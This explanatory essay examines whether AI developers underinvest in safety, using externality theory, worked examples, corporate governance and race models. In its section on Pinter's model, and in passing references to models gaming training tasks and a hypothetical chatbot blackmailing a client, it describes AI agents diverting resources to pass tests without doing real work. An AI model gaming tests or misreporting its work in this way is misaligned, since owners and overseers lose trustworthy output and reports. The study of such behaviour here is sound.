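# Do profit-motivated AI developers underinvest in safety and transparency?

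## What underinvestment means and how to measure it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some of their leaders have warned for years that the technology could end in disaster. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a 2015 email that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita quotes the email from Elon Musk's later lawsuit against the company. Yet as far as outsiders can tell, frontier developers put only a small share of their money, computing power and staff into preventing such a disaster. OpenAI warned in 2019 that competitive pressure could cause AI companies to "under-invest in safety".

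To show that AI developers underinvest in safety and transparency, a critic has to identify a better level of investment and explain who would be better off at that level. A small share of spending is not enough evidence by itself, just as the small share of a bank's budget that goes to vault doors doesn't show that the doors are too thin.

Safety investment means the money, computing power and staff time that a company spends, and the delay it accepts, to lower the chance or size of harm from AI. Delay counts because a developer gives up revenue when it holds back a finished model for more testing. Transparency means disclosing what the company knows about its models and its conduct, such as test results and incidents. State capacity is a government's ability to understand, test and oversee AI, which depends on expert staff, legal powers and access to information. A developer can increase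 state capacity by giving government testers access to its models, or limit it by lobbying against the powers that testers would need.

Externalities and public goods give economists two standard reasons to expect too little investment in safety and transparency. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. When a bar plays loud music until two in the morning, it doesn't pay for the neighbours' lost sleep. A public good benefits many people whether or not they paid for it, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Everyone on an unlit lane would like a street lamp but would prefer that somebody else buy it. Both problems arise in AI. A cyberattack planned with an AI model may harm people who never bought anything from the model's developer, and a published method for catching dangerous behaviour in models also protects the customers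 of rival firms.

Anthropic's recent stock market listing gives a small example of the first problem. An American company must file a document called an S-1 before selling shares to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at length about dangers to shareholders but said little about dangers to everyone else. Securities law requires companies to describe risks to investors, so the imbalance is weak evidence about Anthropic's attitude, but it does show which losses a company's owners have a financial reason to count.

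### Four levels of spending

The actual level of investment is what a firm spends on safety and transparency now. The private optimum is the level that maximises the firm's own long-run profit. The industry optimum is the level firms would choose if they could agree to maximise their combined profit. The social optimum is the level a decision-maker would choose after counting the harms and benefits to everyone.

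The private and industry levels differ because one firm's accident can hurt its rivals, for instance when frightened customers avoid the whole technology. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News summary of new research, reports that individual firms may prefer a slower and safer race but still find it hard to slow down alone. The industry optimum can also be lower than the level firms choose by themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares market outcomes with the levels that maximise industry profit and market welfare, for everyday errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice. Businesses that build competing products on a developer's model generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because part of each one's gain comes at the others' expense. The developer that supplies the model may spend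 too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work.

Market failure occurs when what is best for a firm differs from what is best for society and competition does not close the gap, whereas firm error occurs when a firm fails to do what is best for itself. Either can exist without the other. A company that judges its own interests correctly may still leave society with far too much risk, and a badly run company may spend too little even when it would bear all the damage itself.

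People often confuse evidence about the social optimum, the level of investment that is best for society, with evidence about the private optimum, the level that is most profitable for the developer. An estimate that an AI catastrophe would cost the world trillions of dollars bears on the social optimum, but it is no reason to think that a developer has misjudged its own profits. A steep fall in a company's share price after an accident bears on the private optimum, since it suggests that the company had strong selfish reasons to prevent the accident. But it does not prove that the company spent too little, because a firm that spends exactly the right amount will still have accidents now and then.

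Market failure and firm error need different remedies. If the cause is market failure, better information for executives will not help much, because they are already doing what is profitable. Somebody has to change what is profitable, through liability, taxes, mandatory standards or an agreement that firms can enforce. If the cause is firm error, audits, accident statistics, expert directors or inquisitive shareholders can raise spending without any new law, and the company benefits financially.

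### A worked illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented for easy arithmetic. Suppose that a firm which spends nothing on safety has a 10% chance of a serious accident, and that each extra billion dollars removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. With *s* for spending in billions of dollars, the probability of an accident is 0.10·e^(−s). If an accident costs *L* billion dollars, the firm wants to minimise the sum of its safety spending and its expected losses:

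s + 0.10·e^(−s)·L

More spending is worthwhile as long as the next dollar saves more than a dollar of expected losses. The saving per extra dollar is 0.10·e^(−s)·L, so the firm should stop where that expression equals 1. This gives

s = ln(0.10·L)

and a remaining accident probability of exactly 1/L.

Suppose an accident costs the firm that causes it $100 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and other damage to the business. The firm's private optimum is then $2.3 billion in safety spending. If three similar rivals would each lose $100 billion from the same accident, the industry loses $400 billion and the industry optimum is $3.7 billion for each firm. If the accident costs society as a whole $10 trillion, the social optimum is $6.9 billion. The table also includes a firm that spends $1 billion. The table's last two columns give safety spending plus the expected losses from that firm's own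 accidents, in billions of dollars.

| Level | Accident cost counted | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Total cost to the firm | Total cost to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | not known | $1 billion | 3.7% | 4.7 | 369 |
| Private optimum | $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 1% | 3.3 | 102 |
| Industry optimum | $400 billion | $3.7 billion | 0.25% | 3.9 | 29 |
| Social optimum | $10 trillion | $6.9 billion | 0.01% | 6.9 | 7.9 |

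The firm that spends $1 billion bears total costs of about $4.7 billion, when spending $2.3 billion would lower them to $3.3 billion. It loses about $1.4 billion through its own error, which we can establish without considering rivals or victims. Above $2.3 billion, every further dollar makes the firm poorer.

An agreement among the four firms could still help them. At the private optimum, each firm spends $2.3 billion on safety and expects to lose $1 billion from its own accidents and $3 billion from its rivals', for a total cost of $6.3 billion. If all four spend $3.7 billion on safety, each firm's total cost falls to $4.7 billion. But a firm that breaks the agreement while the others keep it cuts its total cost to about $4.1 billion, so good intentions alone are unlikely to sustain the agreement. This arithmetic leaves out the prize for finishing first in a real race.

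In the example, the market failure accounts for much more of the spending shortfall ($4.6 billion) than the firm error does ($1.3 billion), but correcting the firm error prevents more harm. It saves society about $267 billion in expected costs, while closing the rest of the gap saves about $94 billion, because the first dollars spent remove the most risk. This result depends on the shape of the curve. If small safety programmes achieved nothing and only very large ones worked, correcting the firm error would do much less good.

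Fixing only the firm's liability or only its beliefs about risk would still leave it spending too little on safety. Suppose the firm spends $1 billion because it believes its risk starts at 2.7% when the truth is 10%. If courts made it pay the full $10 trillion, it would spend $5.6 billion, which is still $1.3 billion short, and the remaining risk would be almost four times the social target. If the firm corrected its belief but its liability stayed the same, it would spend only $2.3 billion.

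The example also shows why underinvestment is hard to measure. An outsider who sees a firm spend $1 billion cannot tell whether that is enough, because it is too little for a firm with $100 billion to lose and exactly right for one with $27 billion to lose. The outsider would need to know how spending affects risk and who would bear the loss, and for AI both are largely guesswork. Companies' own judgements do not fill the gap, because the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a model.

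Even the spending figure depends on what counts as safety. Tsoy counts training that stops a model from giving unqualified advice as safety investment, which is reasonable for that kind of error, but the same training also makes a chatbot easier to sell. An estimate that includes this training will make a developer look more careful than an estimate limited to work on preventing catastrophe.

### How far AI companies maximise profit

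The private optimum is the level of spending that maximizes profit. A company whose owners also care about the public might deliberately spend more, and it would be odd to call this an error. Anthropic and OpenAI both present themselves as such companies. Both are public benefit corporations, a legal form for businesses that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

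A takeover shows most clearly how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used the sale of Twitter to Musk as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, Gadinis said, the offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

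Directors who are permitted to weigh the public interest are not necessarily under pressure to do so. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders, which is why the company added a trust of five people with no financial stake in its results. The trust elects three of seven directors. It also nominates a seventh, who may hold the deciding vote, but Ortutay reports that this appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board, and a committee of the foundation can veto decisions on safety.

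The argument that capital needs override such structures rests on the size of the sums involved. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic alone has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power and had $131 billion on hand. A company with bills that large has to find revenue to match, whoever sits on its board. Suppliers of computing power also have leverage, since no one can train a frontier model without them and they can always serve a competitor. Tallarita doubts that investors will provide this much money without getting some control over strategy.

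Stock market listings give AI developers a new group of owners. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after the largest initial public offering in history, which raised $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had filed confidential paperwork in June for its own listing. An analyst told O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, that the company had few other sources for the capital it needs. By July, it had reportedly postponed the listing until 2027.

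The Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* accepts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sincerely wants to avoid bad outcomes, but holds that his sincerity makes no difference to how the conflict between profit and safety plays out.

The most common example on this side is OpenAI in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit that then controlled the company fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School, who wrote a paper on such arrangements with Idan Reiter, told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed and the safety-minded directors left. Tallarita attributes the outcome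 to investors' profit motive, but the employees' threat suggests that scarce staff can also overrule a board. These employees backed Altman, but staff who cared more about safety could use the same threat to press for it. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, argues that many of the few people able to lead frontier research do not simply go where the pay is highest.

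Fried is more hopeful about Anthropic. As of June, a supermajority of its investors could abolish the trust, and Fried expects this threat to keep the trustees moderate while leaving them some influence. By the time of the S-1, however, the founders held 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so new shareholders cannot outvote them, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Wall Street's influence must then come mainly through the share price and the terms of future fundraising. This arrangement gives real protection against impatient investors, but much weaker protection against the founders if they decide that staying ahead of competitors matters more than caution.

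The evidence fits a picture of Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that need profit to stay at the frontier but have some freedom in how hard they pursue it, rather than as pure profit maximisers. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) makes this test concrete by asking whether the people with authority to pause a release keep that authority after the company misses a revenue target.

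A little freedom to depart from maximizing profit could reduce risk considerably. In the illustration, a firm that gave other people's losses 1% of the weight of its own would act as if an accident cost $199 billion. It would spend $3 billion and cut its accident risk from 1% to 0.5%. At a weight of 10%, the risk would fall to about 0.09%, still nine times the social target.

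## Models of everyday product failures

AI products fail in ordinary ways every day, such as when a chatbot insults a customer or invents a refund policy that the company then has to honour. These failures are common enough for buyers to notice, and the business that deployed the product usually bears some of the damage. If the profit motive leads developers to invest in safety anywhere, it should do so for failures like these.

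The commercial argument for safety is that unreliable products lose customers, so a company recovers what it spends on making its product safer. Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, argues that billions of people fly without worrying because decades of careful work made flying safe, and that cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry, similarly made online business possible. Ralston runs a fund that invests in AI safety startups, so he has a stake in the argument. Air travel only partly supports it, since regulators forced airlines to do much of the safety work. Ralston himself thinks profit alone is unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from AI systems with the wrong goals.

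Some safety work also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This reduces toxic and reckless answers. It also turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, which is what customers pay for, so a developer with no interest in safety would still use it. But profit can only motivate work that a company knows about. A startup that plans a few months ahead may overlook safety work that would pay for itself, which would be an error by the firm rather than a market failure.

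### The alignment tax

The opposite case is the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make an AI system behave as intended, compared with building one that is merely useful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Recent work concentrates on models that reason at length before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" on these models as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems before the training and 76% after it, the tax is four percentage points.

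The size of the tax varies with the method. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off and do not justify assuming that safety must make models less useful. One way researchers have reduced the tax is by freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning while they train it for safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) proposes adding synthetic text to developers' existing training data, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when the tax is low, where the tax includes both lost capability and the difficulty of implementation.

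A four-point fall in a test score may not affect profit if customers never notice it, but it may reduce profit a great deal if they choose between suppliers by comparing scores. To find out how much safety a profit-motivated developer will provide, we need a model of the market.

### How much safety a supply chain buys

Tsoy models one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it may give unqualified legal advice when somebody asks about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, and the provider bears none of it directly. Safety investment means collecting examples for safety training. The game has four stages:

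1. The provider chooses how much safety data to collect, *n*.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety data of its own to add, *k*.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider chooses *n* knowing how the bargaining and the agencies' later choices will respond.

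An agency's cost per unit sold is

a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

Here *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that penalty. *N* is the effective amount of safety data. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than examples from its own customers. If ρ is 0.5, the provider needs 3,600 examples to match 60 of the agency's own.

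Each agency weighs the cost of accidents against the cost of data. Let *A* be the profit it loses when its unit cost rises by one, and λ the price of one example. The agency minimises

A·b/N^β + λ·k

and stops when the next example saves exactly what it costs. That gives a target of

N* = (β·b·A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

and the agency buys the difference between N* and n^ρ, or nothing if the provider has already reached the target. Suppose β is 1 and b·A/λ is 10,000, so that the target is 100. If the provider's data is worth 60, the agency adds 40. If it is worth 90, the agency adds 10, and the chatbot is no safer than before. Only when the provider's contribution passes 100 does the customer get a safer product.

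Competition pushes this target above the industry optimum, because an agency that cuts its accident costs wins some of its extra customers from rivals. Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency's profit is more sensitive to its costs than joint profit is, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

where *m* is the number of agencies and γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.3. If β is 1, each agency then aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit.

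Spending above the industry optimum is not necessarily wasteful, because it can also benefit consumers. Tsoy's measure of "market welfare" adds consumers' gains from their purchases to the industry's profit. In the same example, the agencies' target is about 3% below the level that maximises market welfare. If their products are closer substitutes, with γ at 0.8, the target is about 9% above that level. More competitors don't always lead to more safety either. As the number of agencies grows, each one sells less and has less to gain from a safer chatbot, so it lowers its target.

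By the time the provider negotiates fees, it has already paid for its safety data and cannot get the money back. Each agency and the provider then split the gain from their deal according to bargaining power, taking the other deals as given. If the provider's share is half, it receives half the benefit of its safety work but bears the whole cost. With a flat subscription fee and ρ at 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit, as long as the agencies are still adding their own. Developers often charge by the token, a unit of text, and such fees reduce the provider's incentive further.

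As long as the agencies add enough safety work to reach their own target, the provider's shortfall makes safety more expensive but doesn't make the product less safe, because five agencies each buy what the provider could have bought once for all of them. They would pay the provider to do more, but they negotiate separately and none wants to pay for the other four. The product can end up less safe than it should be when the provider should have gone beyond the agencies' target. Even then, the provider may not underinvest, because an agency's wish to outdo its rivals also raises what it will pay for a safer model.

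Frontier AI has several providers, not one. Tsoy sketches this case in an appendix and concludes that competition would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged, as long as switching providers is costly for customers. The argument is informal, so it should carry less weight than the main results.

### What standards, fines and subsidies do

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the agencies' products has no effect if it is below the level the agencies would choose anyway. A higher standard makes them raise their products to that level, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A minimum standard for the provider never lowers total safety either. A moderate one raises industry profit and market welfare if the agencies are still buying data, because it makes the provider do work that the agencies wanted but did not pay for. If either standard is too strict, agencies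 may give up the chatbot or the provider may leave the market.

Fines for accidents raise *b*, which raises the target. In the example with β at 1, doubling *b* raises the target by 41%. Fines also reduce everyone's profit, which may slow the adoption of a useful product. Subsidies avoid that problem but need public money, and a regulator has to give them to the right party. While the agencies are still buying data, a subsidy to them makes the product safer, whereas a subsidy to the provider mostly saves the agencies money. Once the provider has passed the agencies' target, only a subsidy to the provider raises safety.

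These results assume perfect enforcement. A regulator would have to measure each product's accident probability and impose fines large enough to make cheating pointless. The model also assumes that more safety data never makes the chatbot less useful, so there is no alignment tax. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The accident curve comes from research on how errors decline as training data grows, and nobody has shown that the chance of a catastrophe declines in the same way.

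Market welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. Tsoy shows that counting this harm can lower the best level of safety. Safer chatbots are cheaper to run, so agencies sell more. If training cannot remove most of the harm, the extra sales can do more damage than the extra training prevents. This is a reason to limit the use of such a product rather than to make it with less care.

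### When a weak standard backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less encouraging result about minimum standards. In their setup, a generalist builds an AI model and a specialist adapts it for one use. Before either invests, the two agree on how to share revenue. The generalist then sets an initial level of safety, which the specialist can raise. Revenue rises in proportion to final safety, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

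The table uses the values in their worked examples and splits revenue equally throughout.

| Minimum standard | Generalist's safety level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

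Without a standard, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety the generalist delivers, so a generalist who does less ends up with a less safe product and lower revenue. A standard of 0.49 for the specialist, just below the level the two reach without one, removes this penalty. The generalist can now do nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference. Final safety falls slightly, and the specialist loses nearly all of its profit. Safety falls to the same level if the two renegotiate their shares once they know the standard.

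Tsoy finds no such effect because its model differs in two assumptions. In Tsoy's model, the agencies top up to a fixed target even without a law, so a standard below that target changes nobody's behaviour. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds a fixed amount unless the standard requires more. Tsoy's provider also negotiates its fee after investing, so the agencies pay it less if it leaves more work to them. Laufer and colleagues' generalist has already secured its share of revenue, so it can leave work to the specialist without reducing that share, up to the point where the specialist would quit. Backfiring appears to need both of Laufer and colleagues' assumptions, since changing either one removes it.

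Developers usually publish prices when they release a model, which is closer to Tsoy's order of events, although long-term revenue-sharing deals also exist. The drop in the example is only from 0.50 to 0.49, but it is reasonable to worry that a rule for applications could let model developers relax.

The last row of the table may matter more, because it shows that standards for both parties double the level of safety and make both richer. Without the standards, each party would have liked to promise the other more investment, but the specialist would have done better by breaking its promise when the time came. The law makes the promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. They also simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which the parties invest in performance as well as safety. Standards again backfired when they were slightly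 below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist, while standards that fell about equally on both parties could benefit both.

### When the product works against its owner

In these two models, firms buy safety. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies firms whose AI agents use computing capacity in ways the owners never authorised. An agent at a software company might use part of its capacity to pass performance tests without producing working software. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices restrain such behaviour in an economy where wages and prices adjust to what everyone does.

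If *d* is the capacity that an agent diverts, the agent maximises

m·Π + ψ·log(1 + d/d₀)

The first term is the firm's profit, Π, multiplied by the fraction *m* that people can expect to keep after losses. The second is the agent's reward for apparent success, where ψ is the reward's weight and d₀ determines how quickly it declines. The owner doesn't value this term but cannot directly control how the agent uses its capacity.

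Prices limit how much capacity the agents divert. If they all divert a lot, little useful AI work remains, so firms want fewer engineers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents' objective includes profit, they move some capacity back to useful work. If ψ is low enough, an agent with the wrong objective may divert nothing.

Prices do not correct the harm that one firm's agents do to other firms. As an example, Pinter cites a July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the model, the probability of a loss that hits the whole economy is 1 − e^(−ξX), where *X* is total diversion and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. An owner takes this probability into account when valuing an investment, but treats it as given, because one firm hardly affects it. Such a loss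 would reduce profits but not the agents' test scores. As it becomes more likely, useful work becomes less rewarding relative to diversion, so the agents divert more, which raises the risk further. For one set of invented values, the same economy can settle with about 3%, 35% or 87% of its AI capacity diverted.

Whether this supports curbing AI investment depends on the structure of the economy. In an economy with a single sector, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off unless the feedback from risk is very strong. In Pinter's illustration, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best. The gap is partly due to the added risk. It also arises because wages rise when all firms expand together, which makes useful AI work less profitable, so the agents divert more than any single owner expected.

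The answer can change when there are two sectors. Suppose one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and people need both. More AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and expensive, which draws the software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's main example, people gain from a small cut in AI capacity in one sector or a small expansion in the other. The expansion raises welfare in 25 of 27 variations, although it reduces total diversion in only 14. A small charge on AI capacity in both sectors raises welfare in all 27, but only slightly. A charge equal to 10% of the average marginal cost of installing capacity raises welfare by about as much as a 0.047% rise in consumption would.

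Pinter's results on verification are the most relevant to underinvestment in safety. Verification includes, for example, hidden tests that owners can pay for to make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that doesn't work. More verification does not always help. When every firm does more of it, useful output grows and wages rise, which cancels part of the benefit. Without the common risk, firms would buy too much verification. But moving a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare in the one-sector model, because it lowers the risk without reducing useful output. This result supports shifting spending toward verification more clearly than it supports a general cut in AI investment.

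The size of the problem is unknown. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values and got twelve assessments. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied imply chances of about 68% and 83%. These figures are language models' guesses about a hypothetical software industry, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory.

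### Are safety failures harder to blame on one supplier?

In Tsoy's model, an agency with a safer chatbot takes customers from its rivals. One argument is that this rarely happens with safety in frontier AI. If ChatGPT cannot solve a client's problem, Anthropic can easily show that Claude can, and the client switches. But if ChatGPT blackmails a client, Anthropic will struggle to show that Claude is safer, because such events are rare, and the client may lose faith in AI in general. If this is right, developers will share safety research while keeping other research secret, because each suffers from the others' accidents. They will also do too little safety research, because much of the benefit goes to rivals.

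Rare failures are statistically hard to compare. A tester needs about 350 tries with each model to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 60% one (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). Distinguishing a model that fails dangerously once in 20,000 uses from one that fails once in 10,000 takes about 470,000 tries with each, which no ordinary customer can do. Specialist testers can partly overcome this problem by automating tests and deliberately provoking failures, but a model may behave differently in a test than in real use.

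After the Hugging Face incident, everybody knew whose agents were involved. A conspicuous accident can therefore damage one company in particular, even if customers could not have ranked the suppliers beforehand. A later section examines the evidence on how buyers and investors react.

The argument also fits some safety work poorly. Developers try to make their models refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. A customer whose harmless request is refused can put it to a rival's model within a minute. Customers can judge this kind of failure as easily as any other feature, so Tsoy's assumption that firms compete over safety is reasonable here.

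Both predictions depend on whether one firm's accident hurts or helps its rivals. In the previous section's invented example, an accident that cost the firm $100 billion also cost each of its three rivals $100 billion, so the firm's private optimum of $2.3 billion was too low for the industry. If frightened customers instead switch to the rivals and each rival gains $20 billion, the industry's net loss is $40 billion. The industry's optimum then falls to $1.4 billion, and the firm spends too much by that measure. In both cases the firm spends far less than the social optimum.

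The same distinction affects whether firms share their safety methods. A firm has a selfish reason to share them if its rivals' accidents hurt it, but a reason to withhold them if it gains customers from those accidents. We should therefore expect firms to share the most, and safety work to fall furthest below the industry optimum, for rare and frightening failures. Sharing can also deepen the shortfall, since a company that expects its rivals to publish their methods can wait for them to do the work.

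Developers publish safety research. OpenAI's researchers described their use of human feedback in 2022, and Pinter draws on a 2025 paper in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic report that models learned to game their training tasks. This fits the prediction only loosely. Fear of rivals' accidents does not explain very well why OpenAI published its work on human feedback, which was commercially valuable. Companies also publish to attract researchers and to look responsible. A better test would compare what they publish about rare dangers with what they publish about everyday reliability, where the argument predicts more secrecy because a safer product wins customers.

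## Models of a race with a risk of catastrophe

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, the failures that frontier developers have warned about most. Researchers usually study these with race models, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety and the first to finish gains most. In these models, a disaster also ruins the firms, so they have a selfish reason to prevent it. They still take large risks, because a firm that slows down lowers its chance of winning while much of the risk from its rivals remains.

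### Racing to the precipice

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster. Here *e* is the level of enmity, where 0 means a team doesn't care who wins and 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

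Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s*·*e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A higher μ makes it safer, because skill then matters more than risk-taking. The table shows the probability of disaster for μ = 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

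| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes this race more dangerous for the teams. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity *e*. If it were any more cautious, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. If the two are nearly level, the leader takes almost no precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, so adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger by making a weak winner less likely. For example, when μ is 4 and *e* is 0.5, the risk of catastrophe is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

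*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, describes the race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Cooperating here means keeping investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and companies that do so can still compete on everything else. When one company cuts safety to move faster, its rivals expect to finish lower in the race, which gives them a reason to cut safety too.

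Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the bottom. They also accept that the advantage of being first may be weak in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research, and that AI may be a race to stay ahead with no finish line. They list five conditions that help companies cooperate:

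- The companies trust each other.
- They gain a lot if all of them cooperate.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that cheats gains little.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

### A small race worked through

This race is an invented illustration, simpler than the published models. Each of *n* firms puts a share *x* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. It wins with probability *x* divided by the total of all the firms' shares, and a win ends in disaster with probability *x*. A safe win is worth 1. A firm that loses the race, or wins with a disaster, gets nothing. If the rivals' shares add up to *Y*, the firm's expected payoff is

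x·(1 − x)/(x + Y)

The firm should stop adding speed when a little more no longer raises this payoff. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − 2x)·(x + Y) − x·(1 − x) = 0

which simplifies to Y = x² + 2xY. The firms are identical, so in equilibrium *Y* equals (n − 1)·x. Putting that in and dividing by *x* gives

n − 1 = x·(2n − 1), so x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

Every firm carries the same risk, so *x* is also the probability that the race ends in disaster. That probability is 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five, and approaches 50% as more firms join.

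The next table shows how two firms fare under different arrangements. In the second row, firm A commits to the level that is best for it, knowing that firm B will respond.

| Arrangement | A's share for speed | B's share for speed | Risk of disaster | A's payoff | B's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A commits to going slower | 28% | 32% | 30% | 0.337 | 0.362 |
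| A rule holds both to 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| B breaks the 10% rule | 10% | 23% | 19% | 0.271 | 0.537 |

Both firms are much better off under the 10% rule than without it, but either would do better still by breaking it. The firms lose nothing by waiting in this race, so ideally they would agree to move very slowly. Real firms lose revenue while they wait, so the best pace for the industry as a whole would be somewhat faster.

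### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

The most detailed economic study of how the number of firms affects the risk of catastrophe is *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms divide the same total resources, a larger share goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom.

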